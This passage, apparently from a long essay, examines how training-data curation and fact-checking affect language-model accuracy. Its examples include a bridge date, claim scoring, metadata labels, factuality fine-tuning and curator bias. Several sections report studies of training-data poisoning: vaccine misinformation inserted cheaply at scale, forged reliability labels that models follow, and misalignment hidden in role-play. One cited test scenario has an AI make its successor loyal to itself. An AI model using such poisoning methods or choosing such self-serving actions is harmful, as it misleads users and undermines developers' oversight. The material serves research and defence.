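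Labelling keeps all three texts at full weight, but the model learns to give 1931 after a high label and 1932 after a low one. Anyone who asks it for high-scoring text will get the wrong year. Rewriting could do the most damage, because a program that changes low-scoring claims to match high-scoring ones would change the archive's date to 1931. All three texts would then agree, and the collection would contain no sign of the mistake unless the curator had kept the originals.

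### From claim scores to a document score

ClaimTrust scores whole documents, but with a checker that scores single claims, the curator has to combine the scores. For example, a page of local history might have 20 claims, of which 19 score 0.95 and one, the date of the bridge, scores 0.19.

| Rule | Score of the page | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.91 | hides a serious error among many sound claims |
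| Minimum | 0.19 | one error, by the writer or the checker, decides everything |
| Product | 0.07 | falls as the page gets longer |

If the claims are independent, the product of their scores is the probability that they are all true. A page with 20 claims scoring 0.95 each gets 0.36 and fails a threshold of 0.5, while a page with a single claim at 0.6 passes. Taking the 20th root of the product removes the effect of length, but it also brings the score of the page with the bad date back up to 0.88.

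If the curator uses the minimum score, one wrong date removes 19 sound claims, some of which may appear nowhere else. It also removes whatever else the page offers, such as a clear explanation of how engineers test girders.

A weighted mean could count central claims more than passing remarks. A wrong opening date for a bridge would then matter a lot in a history of the bridge and very little in a recipe that mentions it. But someone has to decide which claims are central, and even a passing remark can do harm if it gives the wrong dose of a medicine.

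### Acting on single sentences

The curator can keep the page and act only on the false sentence. One method is to leave the sentence in place but take its tokens out of the loss. If mᵢ is 1 for tokens in a rejected sentence and 0 for all others, and ℓᵢ is the loss at token i, the program minimises

Σ (1 − mᵢ) ℓᵢ.

When a sentence is taken out of the loss, the model still reads it but no longer learns to write it. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this method under ideal conditions in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*. They replaced about a tenth of the tokens in a training set with wrong but plausible words, so they knew exactly where the errors were. They measured the damage by how much worse the trained model predicted clean text. Taking the wrong words out of the loss recovered none of the damage, and a GPT-2 model ended up slightly worse than with no correction.

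Yuan and colleagues explain this by noting that a model learns both to predict a token and to use it to predict what follows. If page A later mentions a tenth anniversary in 1941, a model that reads the masked "1931" still learns to associate the two years.

They then kept every loss and instead marked each wrong word in the model's input, so that later predictions could take the mark into account. This recovered 39% of the damage in GPT-2 and 41% in another small model, SmolLM2. The errors were single wrong words, not false claims, and no claim graph will locate errors perfectly. Even so, the result suggests that masking a false sentence may not make it harmless.

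A curator can also add a loss term at particular tokens. *PRISM* (2026), a fine-tuning method unrelated to the dataset of the same name, extracts atomic facts and the dependencies between them. It keeps the ordinary loss on every token and adds a second term only at selected tokens that state facts.

### Labels and source tags

Labels on whole documents could let a model learn which sources to rely on. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this in two stages. They gave famous people made-up names, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on definitions of these names and questions about them. Each definition began with one of two random strings, one used only for definitions that agreed with the answers to the questions and the other only for definitions that did not.

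In the second stage, the model was trained only on new definitions, with no questions to show which were right. It still made more use of those with the reliable string. The differences were small but statistically significant, and they grew with model size. The model also learned some of the unreliable definitions. On one type of question, it did better with definitions that carried a string it hadn't seen before than with those that carried the reliable one, which the researchers couldn't explain.

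Later work has mostly used labels to speed up pretraining. In an experiment in *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, and putting a special token in front of the useful texts greatly increased how much the model learned from them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) put each web page's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of its text, but left the names out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on a set of benchmarks after 160 billion tokens as an ordinary one did after 240 billion.

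The label also gave users some control. The model scored 7.3 percentage points higher on common-sense questions when they were preceded by the address of a trivia site than when they were preceded by the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. But training with scrambled addresses also worked, so the main benefit seems to come from grouping pages by source. The labels don't need to show which sources are good, so a curator could label pages by source without using the claim graph.

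Quality scores can have a similar effect if they are precise enough. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) labelled pages with a score for educational value. When they gave the score to one decimal place, the model needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. When they rounded it to one of three whole numbers, prepending the label had no noticeable effect. This suggests giving a claim score as 0.73 instead of "high". However, educational value isn't the same as truth, and none of these pretraining experiments tested whether the model learned fewer false claims.

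Labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that models trained with labels did worse on short prompts, because they were less able to infer the missing information from so little text. The same problem could affect short questions such as "When did the bridge open?"

A model can also learn to rely too much on the label. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the label "(Reward: 5)" always appeared next to the right answer. When they moved the label to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer 97% to 100% of the time. Without the label, the same models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem. Telling the models to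 ignore the label barely helped.

Models relied on the marks more when the marks had been more accurate in training. On a set of science questions, a model followed misplaced marks 95% of the time if the marks had always been right in training, but only 5% of the time if they had been right half the time. A better claim graph could therefore make a model easier to fool, since anyone can type "reliability: 0.95" at the top of a web page. A developer could reduce this risk by using a special token for the label and stripping that token from all text that users and websites supply. Jia and Wu placed their marks next to individual answers, so labels at the top of long documents may influence a model less.

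A model can also learn to write reliability labels itself. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) scores each step of a model's reasoning with an automatic fact-checker, VeriScore, and sorts the scores into verbal reliability levels. The model then learns to write these levels as it reasons and to commit in its final answer only to what it has rated as reliable.

### Documents marked as false

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that when a curator keeps a false document and writes "this is false" at the top, a model often doesn't treat the label as a reader would. For each false claim, they had language models write 40,000 supporting documents, such as news articles and textbook chapters, and then fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents and the same number of ordinary web pages. The claims ranged from believable ones, such as a wrong account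 of a recent event, to egregious ones, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. Another version also listed which parts were false. Both notices weakened the models' belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the others. Even calling a text "a fake document from Makebelievistan" made no difference to the more plausible claims. When asked, the models could easily tell that such documents were untrustworthy, but they still learned the content during training.

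The researchers did prevent this by replacing the documents with conversations in which an instruction listed the false claims and told the model to pretend they were true. Without the instruction, the trained model no longer asserted them. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role rather than how it answers in its normal character. The same approach worked less well in documents, which make up most pretraining data.

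These results may differ from those of Krasheninnikov and colleagues because the labels came with different training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues included questions whose answers showed which definitions to use, so the model could reduce its loss by treating the reliable and unreliable strings differently. *Believe It or Not* included no such questions with its notices, and using a false claim still helped the model predict the rest of each document. If this explains the difference, a curator who labels false pages should also add questions and answers that contradict them. Neither experiment tested this on a pretraining corpus.

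### Correcting the text

Rewriting removes the false statement instead of warning about it. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared the two kinds of text using Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that New South Wales police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. According to the police, 183 people faced legal action over the fires, but only 24 were charged with lighting them deliberately.

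The researchers mixed 100 passages into a much larger body of training text, using misleading posts for one model, corrected versions for another and neutral text for a third. They trained three copies of each model and asked each copy 12 questions about the fires. The claim that police had made arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the misleading posts, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after the neutral text. Correcting the posts therefore removed most of the effect, and the difference between 3 and 1 is too small to mean much.

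But models still repeated the arson story when the posts gave the right figure of 24 and kept the misleading wording about arrests. A program that works on atomic claims might make the same mistake, fixing the figure in one claim and leaving the false relation in another. In the bridge example, changing the opening year on page A from 1931 to 1932 would make it inconsistent with the anniversary, which would still be in 1941.

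A passage that a model writes into the middle of a human text may also not fit what follows. Yuan and colleagues had a model replace stretches of 32 tokens in human text. The first human token after each stretch was harder to predict than after random tokens, because the model's text was fluent but led in a different direction. Their model wasn't given the text that came next, so a program that rewrites a passage using the whole page as input should do better.

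Correcting the data before training may also work better than correcting the model later. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and used the models' yes-or-no answers in a game that requires picking the right capital. Later training on the truth restored their direct answers but not their decisions in the game.

### Removing bad examples and adding good ones

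The uses of a score described so far start from documents already in the collection, but a curator can also write new ones, and for examples of conduct this may matter more than filtering. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web data. The second was trained on data filtered with a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and removed most text about AI. The other two were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

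The researchers then gave each model scenarios with a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. In one, an AI designing its successor could make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. One set of scenarios came from articles, and the synthetic documents covered similar situations. A second set came from textbooks and had no matching documents.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
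|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, even on the textbook questions. Doing both worked about as well as adding examples alone. The advantage remained after later training for safety and helpfulness. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding good examples also lowered average performance on seven capability benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

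A developer could also add the new documents to an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. A model trained on them only in the last 1% of its training before fine-tuning ended up at 15.2%, compared with 13.2% for one trained on them throughout.

This comparison tests claim removal only indirectly, because the filter removed nearly everything about AI, including accurate and favourable text, whereas a claim graph would remove particular claims. Random guessing between the two options would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may partly reflect the lack of a firm tendency. Tice and colleagues also trained each model only once and measured choices in short written scenarios, not conduct in real tasks. The result supports adding examples of good behaviour, but it doesn't show that adding true statements works better than removing false ones.

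### Why a model may need to know false claims

Many of the added documents described an AI that considered the misaligned action and rejected it. The filtered model's training data had contained almost nothing about such situations, and Tice and colleagues think the model probably hadn't learned the relevant considerations. Removing text about AI could also leave a model with a poor understanding of AI, which would make it less useful for safety research or policy advice.

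The same reasoning applies to false claims. A model trained only on text that gives 1932 as the bridge's date can give the right date, but it can't explain why several websites give 1931. A model trained without any examples of a popular vaccine myth may not recognise the myth in a parent's question, or identify the evidence that answers it.

Some experiments suggest that bad examples help a model to tell good from bad. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters on different shares of toxic text. Models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly internally, which made it easier to suppress afterwards. In *Alignment Pretraining*, a model trained with added bad examples also made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model after both had gone through the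 same later training. This may not hold for false claims, because toxic language is recognizable from its wording, while a sentence with the wrong year reads just like one with the right year.

A model trained on a mix of true and false claims won't necessarily learn to favour the true ones. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution half of the probability. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave it 59%, but three smaller models did not favour it. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, none of the four models favoured the correct solution. A copied wrong date such as 1931 is more like the consistent errors, since the same wrong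 answer appears on every page.

Training a model on falsehoods presented as true may also do wider damage. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* describes small experiments with a probe, a simple program that uses a model's internal numbers to estimate whether the model treats a statement as true. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the gap between the probe's average scores for true and false statements was 0.88. It fell to between 0.67 and 0.78 after training on documents that supported a false claim, and stayed about the same after training on ordinary conversations. But training on maths problems also reduced it to 0.75, so falsehoods may not be the only cause of the drop.

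A safer way to teach a false claim is to present it as something people say, together with the evidence against it. For the bridge, the curator could replace page B with "Several websites give 1931, but the archive record gives 1932, and at least one of the websites copied its date from another." The replacement asserts only the true date, so the model doesn't have to rely on a warning at the top. But a program that wrote such texts from ClaimTrust's scores would present 1931 as correct and the archive record as the mistake.

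## Experiments on whether better-checked data makes more accurate models

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing the same model trained with and without a full claim graph, but researchers have tested parts of the system. In one experiment, removing true claims from the training data made a model more accurate.

### Fine-tuning on checked claims

The most detailed comparison is in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, which tested its small pipeline on three models with about 7 billion parameters each. For one of them, Mistral, the experiment on biographies went as follows:

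1. The researchers took the opening sections of Wikipedia pages about 7,207 people as reference text. They also had Mistral write ten biographies of each person.
2. They split the texts into atomic claims and filtered them in two ways. The document filter kept a claim if MiniCheck, the small checking model, found support for it on the person's Wikipedia page. The other filter was a probe that used Mistral's internal numbers to estimate whether each claim was true.
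3. They kept the same number of claims per text in each version and had another model merge them into a paragraph. If a person had no claims left, the training text became a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, I don't know much about" that person.
4. They fine-tuned Mistral on each version and had it write about 932 other people. MiniCheck compared the claims in these answers with Wikipedia.

| Training data | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Refusals |
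|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Reference text | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Reference text, filtered by probe | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Mistral's text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Mistral's text, filtered by documents | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Mistral's text, filtered by probe | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

The best evidence that checking helps is the difference of 16 percentage points between the document filter and the random filter. Both started from the same text and kept the same number of claims, so the choice of claims probably explains the difference. But random filtering produced about half of the total improvement, because the model learned to write less and to refuse more often.

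The percentages also don't show that the model gave much less correct information after fine-tuning. An average answer had about 19 supported claims and 44 unsupported ones before fine-tuning, and about 8 supported and 2.5 unsupported after fine-tuning on the best data. The fine-tuned model also refused to answer almost three times in ten.

Some of the remaining claims contain little information. One entire answer was "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence." Two people rated 100 of the best model's answers for detail on a scale from 0 to 2, and the average was 0.95.

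In this experiment, MiniCheck filtered the claims, supplied the labels for training the probe and graded the final answers. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the model learning to write the kind of claim that MiniCheck accepts.

### Why true facts can make a model less accurate

The researchers treated every claim in the reference text as true, but training on it produced a less accurate model than training on Mistral's own filtered text. Removing the claims that the probe rejected raised accuracy from 54.9% to 66.9%, even though those claims were presumably true.

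The likely reason is that training on unfamiliar facts teaches a model to guess. Suppose a curator fine-tunes a model on the correct opening date of a bridge that was not in its earlier training data. The model may learn the date, but it may also learn to answer questions about obscure bridges with a specific year. It would then make up a year when someone asks about another obscure bridge.

Several results in the paper fit this explanation. The researchers estimated how often each person's name appears in pretraining data. For Mistral, the advantage of the probe over the document filter was nearly three times as large for the least-mentioned quarter of people as for the most-mentioned quarter. (For medical terms, frequency made little difference.)

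The effect was clearer on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions. Fine-tuning Mistral on correct answers reduced its accuracy from 68.3% to 44.2%. Fine-tuning it on its own answers, filtered using documents, raised accuracy to 72.9%, although the model then refused 19% of the questions. The probe did slightly worse than the document filter, at 71.0%.

Learning facts can't explain the whole improvement. When the researchers fine-tuned Mistral only on plots of books and films, again using its own text and the probe, its accuracy on biographies rose from 29.6% to 68.6%. It couldn't have learned about these people's lives from the plots, so it had probably learned to hold back when it was unsure, and it refused 44.5% of the time.

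This is a problem for using a claim graph in fine-tuning, because even a perfect graph would approve many true claims that the model hasn't already learned. The curator would need a second score for how well the model has learned each claim. The finding may not apply to pretraining, where a model starts with no knowledge and learns most of its facts.

### Filtering by the model's own beliefs

The data the probe selected produced a more accurate model than the data that passed the document filter, even though the data itself was less accurate. Wikipedia supported only 85.6% of its claims, though some of the others may have been true but missing from Wikipedia. The probe also tended to select vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, it selected the claim that he "published books" but not the claim that he became a professor at the University of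 Halle.

A model that filters data by its own beliefs may also keep its errors. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, imagines a chatbot from 1543 that learned from church texts. When asked about Copernicus, it honestly answers that the Earth doesn't go round the Sun. If such a model chose its own training data, it would throw out Copernicus's book.

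The method worked for biographies because the claims Mistral "believed" were mostly right. As with Deductive Closure Training, there is much less reason to expect an improvement on subjects where the model is mostly wrong. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* also warns that a model may have less knowledge about people of some genders or races, so the training may make it refuse questions about them more often.

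Probes don't always measure a model's beliefs well, either. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, criticise three common assumptions:

- Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one scale inside the model.
- Labels based on human knowledge match what the model has learned.
- The last token of a statement carries the signal.

The probes in the biography experiment relied on all three.

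Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on simple statements about cities, medicines and words. Some statements were about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which the models' training data couldn't have covered. Common probes often confidently labelled these statements true or false. The probes also did worse on subjects outside their own training data. A new probe that reads every token and can label a statement "neither" did better on both the invented statements and the unfamiliar subjects.

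That third answer matters to a curator because a model may have no information about the only archive record of a bridge. A two-way probe must label the record's claim true or false, and a curator who deleted the claims labeled "false" could lose that claim. In the biography experiment, the probe for the Llama 2 model rejected every claim from the Wikipedia text.

### Scattered errors and consistent ones

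Pretraining may discount some errors even when the data is not filtered. In Krestnikov's maths experiments, an 86-million-parameter model modestly favoured correct solutions over random errors, but not over consistent errors.

Comparing the right solution to each problem with a single wrong one would have exaggerated this preference. Suppose that a wrong solution can take ten forms, and that a model with no preference gives the right solution a probability of 50% and each wrong form 5%. The right solution then beats any single wrong one by ten to one. To avoid this, Krestnikov adds up all the wrong solutions that the program for generating errors could have produced:

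share = P(right) / [P(right) + Σ P(wrongᵢ)].

With random errors, the model scored 59.0%, while a model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50%. In simple comparisons, it had favoured the right solution in 87.4% of pairs. Krestnikov relied on such comparisons in the first version of the paper. In the current version, he withdraws several of its claims, including that models resist a false rule more strongly when the rule is more complicated.

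When the errors followed the main consistent false rules, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on model size. It fell below 50% because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. Models with up to 3.08 billion parameters, trained on a similar collection, also scored about 50%. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in each solution. The 86-million-parameter model scored 55.6% against that rule, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for the difference.

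The number of errors also matters more when they are consistent. With four random errors for every right solution, the model still gave the right one 36% of the probability, more than the 20% its frequency would predict. When the four errors were consistent, the model gave the wrong solution a higher probability than the right one in 90% of pairs.

People who organise a campaign to spread a false claim can therefore agree on one story and repeat it, which can give them an advantage over careless writers who each make a different mistake.

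A claim graph that scores pages by agreement would do little to make models more accurate, because it mostly catches scattered errors, which training already discounts to some extent. However, Krestnikov's main experiments used generated maths problems and models far smaller than commercial ones, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a chatbot.

### Misinformation in medical training data

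Alber and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of deliberately adding false claims to training data by putting medical misinformation written by a language model into the Pile, a widely used collection of training text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing one million of 100 billion tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation took about 2,000 articles and increased harmful content by 4.8%.

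TechSpot reports that more than 7% of answers contained incorrect information at the 0.001% level, although this figure is hard to interpret without the rate for a clean model. The models in the study also produced more harmful content on medical subjects that the false articles hadn't targeted. Popular open benchmarks for medical models did not reveal the problem, according to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the team works. A curator who used only those benchmarks might conclude that a claim graph had made no difference, even if it had removed the misinformation.

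The researchers estimated that a similar attack on a version of Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. If a claim filter caught 90% of the articles, the attacker could still get 40,000 through by generating 400,000, for less than $1,000. Checking each article separately would make an attack more expensive but still affordable. Recognising that the articles came from one source would probably help more.

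The NYU Langone team's own defence screens the model's answers, instead of its training data, against a biomedical knowledge graph, which stores relations such as which drug treats which disease. In a simulation, it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. The team doesn't report how often it flagged harmless answers. As with rejected claims, most of the flagged answers could be harmless if harmful ones are rare.

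Screening answers takes less work than checking a whole training set, because the program checks only what the model writes. The developer can also correct an error in the knowledge graph without retraining the model. But the model has still learned the misinformation, and could use it in a decision without stating it.

### Judging factuality during pretraining

Tan and colleagues at Meta check a model's output for false statements during pretraining. Their program splits a text into a beginning and the next 128 tokens. The model in training writes 16 possible continuations, and an already trained model, GPT-OSS-120B, compares each with the human-written one. A continuation gets 1 point if it contains no false statement, 0.5 if it may contain one and 0 if it definitely does, plus points for general quality. The program then trains the model to prefer the best continuation to the worst.

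They applied this to a model that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. Its average score on factuality tests was 42.3 at the start, 44.0 after more ordinary pretraining and 57.6 after training with the judge. They report a 36.2% improvement over the starting model, but the improvement over more ordinary pretraining is 31%.

The three largest gains were on tests that GPT-OSS-120B also graded, so the model may partly have learned to produce text that this judge scores highly. On continuations of web text, the score rose from 35.4 after ordinary pretraining to 63.5. The gains were smaller on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, which have fixed answers. Scores there rose from 21.5 to 27.7 on one measure and from 35.5 to 42.5 on another. The results are still good evidence that feedback on factuality can help during pretraining. A claim graph could give the judge a better reference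 than the human continuation, which might come from page A.

*PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) addresses cases where a model learns a popular falsehood as the more probable answer, as with the bridge's date. The method looks for such falsehoods and uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to improve the model's recall of the facts. The paper reports fewer factual errors on three benchmarks. But a program can identify 1931 as false only if it has a reliable source for the correct year, so this method also depends on earlier checking.

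Both methods change how the model learns from a text, whereas a filter removes the text, which can make the model worse. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of web text and on five filtered versions of it. Some of the filters improved small models, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best when trained for long enough on the unfiltered sample.

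The filters screened for language, repetition and general quality, not truth. The strictest kept 2.1% of the sample, or about 14 million tokens, so the models were trained on the same text many times. Mohri and colleagues mainly measured how well the models predicted other text, and a model can do that well while repeating popular errors. They acknowledge that false text could do harm if it looks just like good text, but they did not find large amounts of it. Their results are a reason to remove false claims instead of whole pages, but they don't show that false claims are harmless.

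### What a claim filter cannot see

Text can mislead even when each of its atomic claims is true. Suppose a page reports that an engineer warned the council about a bridge in March, and that the council's leader sold her house beside the bridge in April. Both claims are true, but many readers will infer that she sold the house because of the warning. A filter that checks claims one at a time would keep the page, and a model trained on it might learn the implied accusation.

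The bushfire experiment by Tian and Rizoiu shows how easily a model can pick up a misleading story. Models learned the arson story from misleading wording even when the right figure appeared alongside it. In the main test, they made 13 of their 15 false statements about arson arrests in response to the ten of 12 questions that didn't mention arson. When asked for a public briefing, models trained on the misleading posts included the story in seven of nine answers.

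A filter also has little to check in text that teaches conduct instead of facts. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

### The missing experiment

A direct test of the whole system would train the same model from scratch on several versions of one collection:

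1. The collection after ordinary quality filtering and removal of copies.
2. The same collection after a full claim graph has removed or reweighted texts.
3. The same collection after a program has removed as much text at random.
4. The same collection after a fact-checking program has filtered it without using links between claims.

The third version would separate the effect of checking from the effect of having less data. The fourth would show whether the links add anything to ordinary fact-checking. Another version could keep the low-scoring texts but label them, although models often learn claims from documents marked as false.

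These comparisons matter because training can change a model in ways unrelated to the accuracy of the data. After Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false capitals, its score on the academic test MMLU fell by 4.39 percentage points. But it was only 0.31 points lower than the score of a model they trained the same way on the true capitals. Without that second model, they might have blamed the false claims for the drop.

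The answers to the test questions should come from sources that the claim graph didn't use. Many questions should be about facts that most pages in the collection get wrong, because on other questions a graph that only favored common claims could look as good as one that identified true ones. The experimenters should also report how many correct claims each model makes and how often it refuses to answer, so that a model can't appear to improve just by writing less.

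A test of a claim graph should include tasks in which the model has to use a fact as well as direct questions, because the two kinds of test can give different results. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per capital, then tested them with direct questions and a capital-guessing game. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. In the game, they chose it only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after training on true statements. But Gemma 2 chose the right capital in the game only 61.7% of the time, compared with 88.1% after training on true statements, and most of its extra mistakes were cities other than the false capital.

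One training run per version wouldn't be enough either. Tian and Rizoiu trained three copies of a model on the same misleading posts, and the copies repeated the arson story in 5, 2 and 8 of their 12 answers each. With 1,000 questions and accuracy near 50%, the margin of error for the difference between two models would be about 4 percentage points, before counting this variation between runs.

The experiment is affordable for a large developer. Tice and colleagues have already run a similar comparison using about 550 billion tokens per model. At the rates estimated earlier for a pretraining corpus, that many tokens would contain about 1.5 billion claims, and comparing the most similar pairs would cost about $66,000 with Jev or $3.5 million with GPT-5.6. The true number of claims is probably higher, and extracting them and checking them against outside evidence would cost extra.

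A university group could start with fine-tuning. It could repeat the biography experiment with a claim graph in place of the document filter, and have people, not MiniCheck, grade the answers.

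## How a curator's outlook enters the data and stays there

Even if a claim graph passed such a test, its results would still depend on choices that no algorithm can make for the curator:

- Which claims to check. When Musk asked for "divisive facts", he wanted statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", as The Decoder reports. Each one might be accurate, but if they all embarrass the same political camp, a model trained on them could learn that this camp is usually wrong.
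- Which sources to trust at the start, such as the official websites that TrustRank's makers chose.
- Which evidence to search, such as the open web or the city archive.
- Where to set the threshold for keeping a text.
- What counts as settled, and so which disputes to filter and which to balance.

### One claim, two training sets

Suppose the council's engineer inspects the bridge and reports that it is unsafe for lorries. A haulage firm then pays a university laboratory to test the bridge under load, and the laboratory reports that it is safe. Two curators score these reports with the weights from truth discovery, where a source with reliability r gets the weight r/(1 − r).

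The first curator trusts the engineer more because the laboratory's client wants the bridge open, while the second trusts the laboratory more because it measured what the engineer only judged by eye.

| | First curator | Second curator |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the engineer | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Reliability of the laboratory | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Probability that the bridge is unsafe | 9/(9 + 1.5) = 86% | 1.5/(1.5 + 9) = 14% |
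| Report that passes a threshold of 0.5 | the engineer's | the laboratory's |

One model learns that the bridge is unsafe for lorries and the other that it is safe. Each curator has a good reason for their setting, and the program works correctly in both cases. With a threshold of 0.1, both curators would have kept both reports.

### The AHA Leaderboard

Temiz's AHA ("AI–human alignment") leaderboard is a small example of a curator writing down most of these choices. He introduced the idea in *The AHA Indicator* (2025) and explained the method more fully in *AHA Leaderboard* (2025).

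Temiz picks a few models to serve as ground truth. He trains one of them only on posts from Nostr, a decentralised social network, because he thinks most truth-seeking people are joining it. He and some friends train another, PickaBrain, on what they consider the best sources of wisdom. He also uses Satoshi 7B for bitcoin and health, and Mike Adams's Neo models for health and herbs.

Temiz then asks other models roughly 1,000 questions on subjects such as nutrition, fasting, alternative medicine and faith. Most are controversial, and he is gradually removing those that aren't. He uses two more models, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 3 27B, to check whether each answer matches the reference model's. In the original version, a match earned one point and a mismatch lost one. He calls the resulting similarity "alignment".

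His reasons are partly sound. Other leaderboards mostly measure skill at tasks such as maths and coding, or which answers the public likes. Neither measures whether a model gives good health advice, and a clever model can still harm someone with bad advice. He is also open about the limits of his method. He accepts that it is fair to call it "somewhat subjective", describes his view as "just an opinion", and says he would gradually remove his own models if he found better ones.

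But the score can't reveal an error in the reference models. Suppose every question has a right answer, yes or no. If a reference model is right on a share q of the questions, the tested model is right on a share a, and their errors are independent, the average score per question is

(2a − 1)(2q − 1).

If the reference model is right on 80% of the questions, a model that is right on 90% scores 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. A model that is right on all of them scores only 0.6, while an exact copy of the reference model, with all its errors, scores 1.

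A score of 0.48 could also mean that the reference model is right on 20% of the questions and the tested model on 10%. This ambiguity doesn't depend on independence. If every right answer became wrong and every wrong answer became right, the same answers would still match, so no score would change.

This makes the leaderboard's trends hard to interpret. *The AHA Indicator* shows scores in several subjects, including health and nutrition, falling over nine months of model releases, and Temiz concludes that models were getting worse. The scores would also have fallen if models had become more accurate on questions that his reference models get wrong. Adding a second model to compare answers makes the matching more reliable but doesn't help with this problem. Removing uncontroversial questions makes the problem worse, because those are the questions on which people could most easily show that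 a reference model was wrong.

Temiz hopes that more contributors will make the work more objective, but that depends on who they are. He looked for model builders with "similar goals as mine", and he may turn a tested model into a reference model if it scores well and he likes it. The members of a panel that grows this way will agree with each other more and more, as copied web pages do, without adding much new evidence.

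He has also trained a model to do better on his own score. *Curation is All You Need* (2025) reports that fine-tuning raised a Qwen 3 model's score from about 0.1 to around 0.5 in about a month. The training material came from more than 200 people chosen by hand and over 8,000 social media users chosen by an algorithm. This is evidence that a very small team can move a model's opinions towards its own, but it doesn't show that the answers improved.

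In the same article, Temiz asks whether a model that calls vaccines safe and effective can count as safe. If his reference models reflect this doubt, a tested model will lose a point for giving the answer that the medical evidence supports. His planned "truth db" could have the same problem if he starts it from the same sources.

### Grokipedia and the plan to rewrite the corpus

Grokipedia applies one company's judgement on a much larger scale. According to Fortune (2025), Musk said that Grok checks a source such as a Wikipedia page for what is true, partly true, false or missing, then rewrites the page. This is close to the checking and rewriting stages of a claim graph.

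The site opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles and had more than 6 million by August 2026. DiResta and Robertson (2026) later found no sign that any article had changed after 24 April, as they reported in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. Editing resumed in late September, and a redesigned version 0.3 followed, as IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026) reported on 1 October.

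Grokipedia still contains errors. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026), who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, counted 32 in the site's article about him, which is labeled "fact-checked by Grok". A second article merges him with a baseball player of the same name. He found no errors in his Wikipedia article, although it is much shorter and contains no criticism of his work. He thinks Wikipedia's editors could learn from how well Grok finds obscure details.

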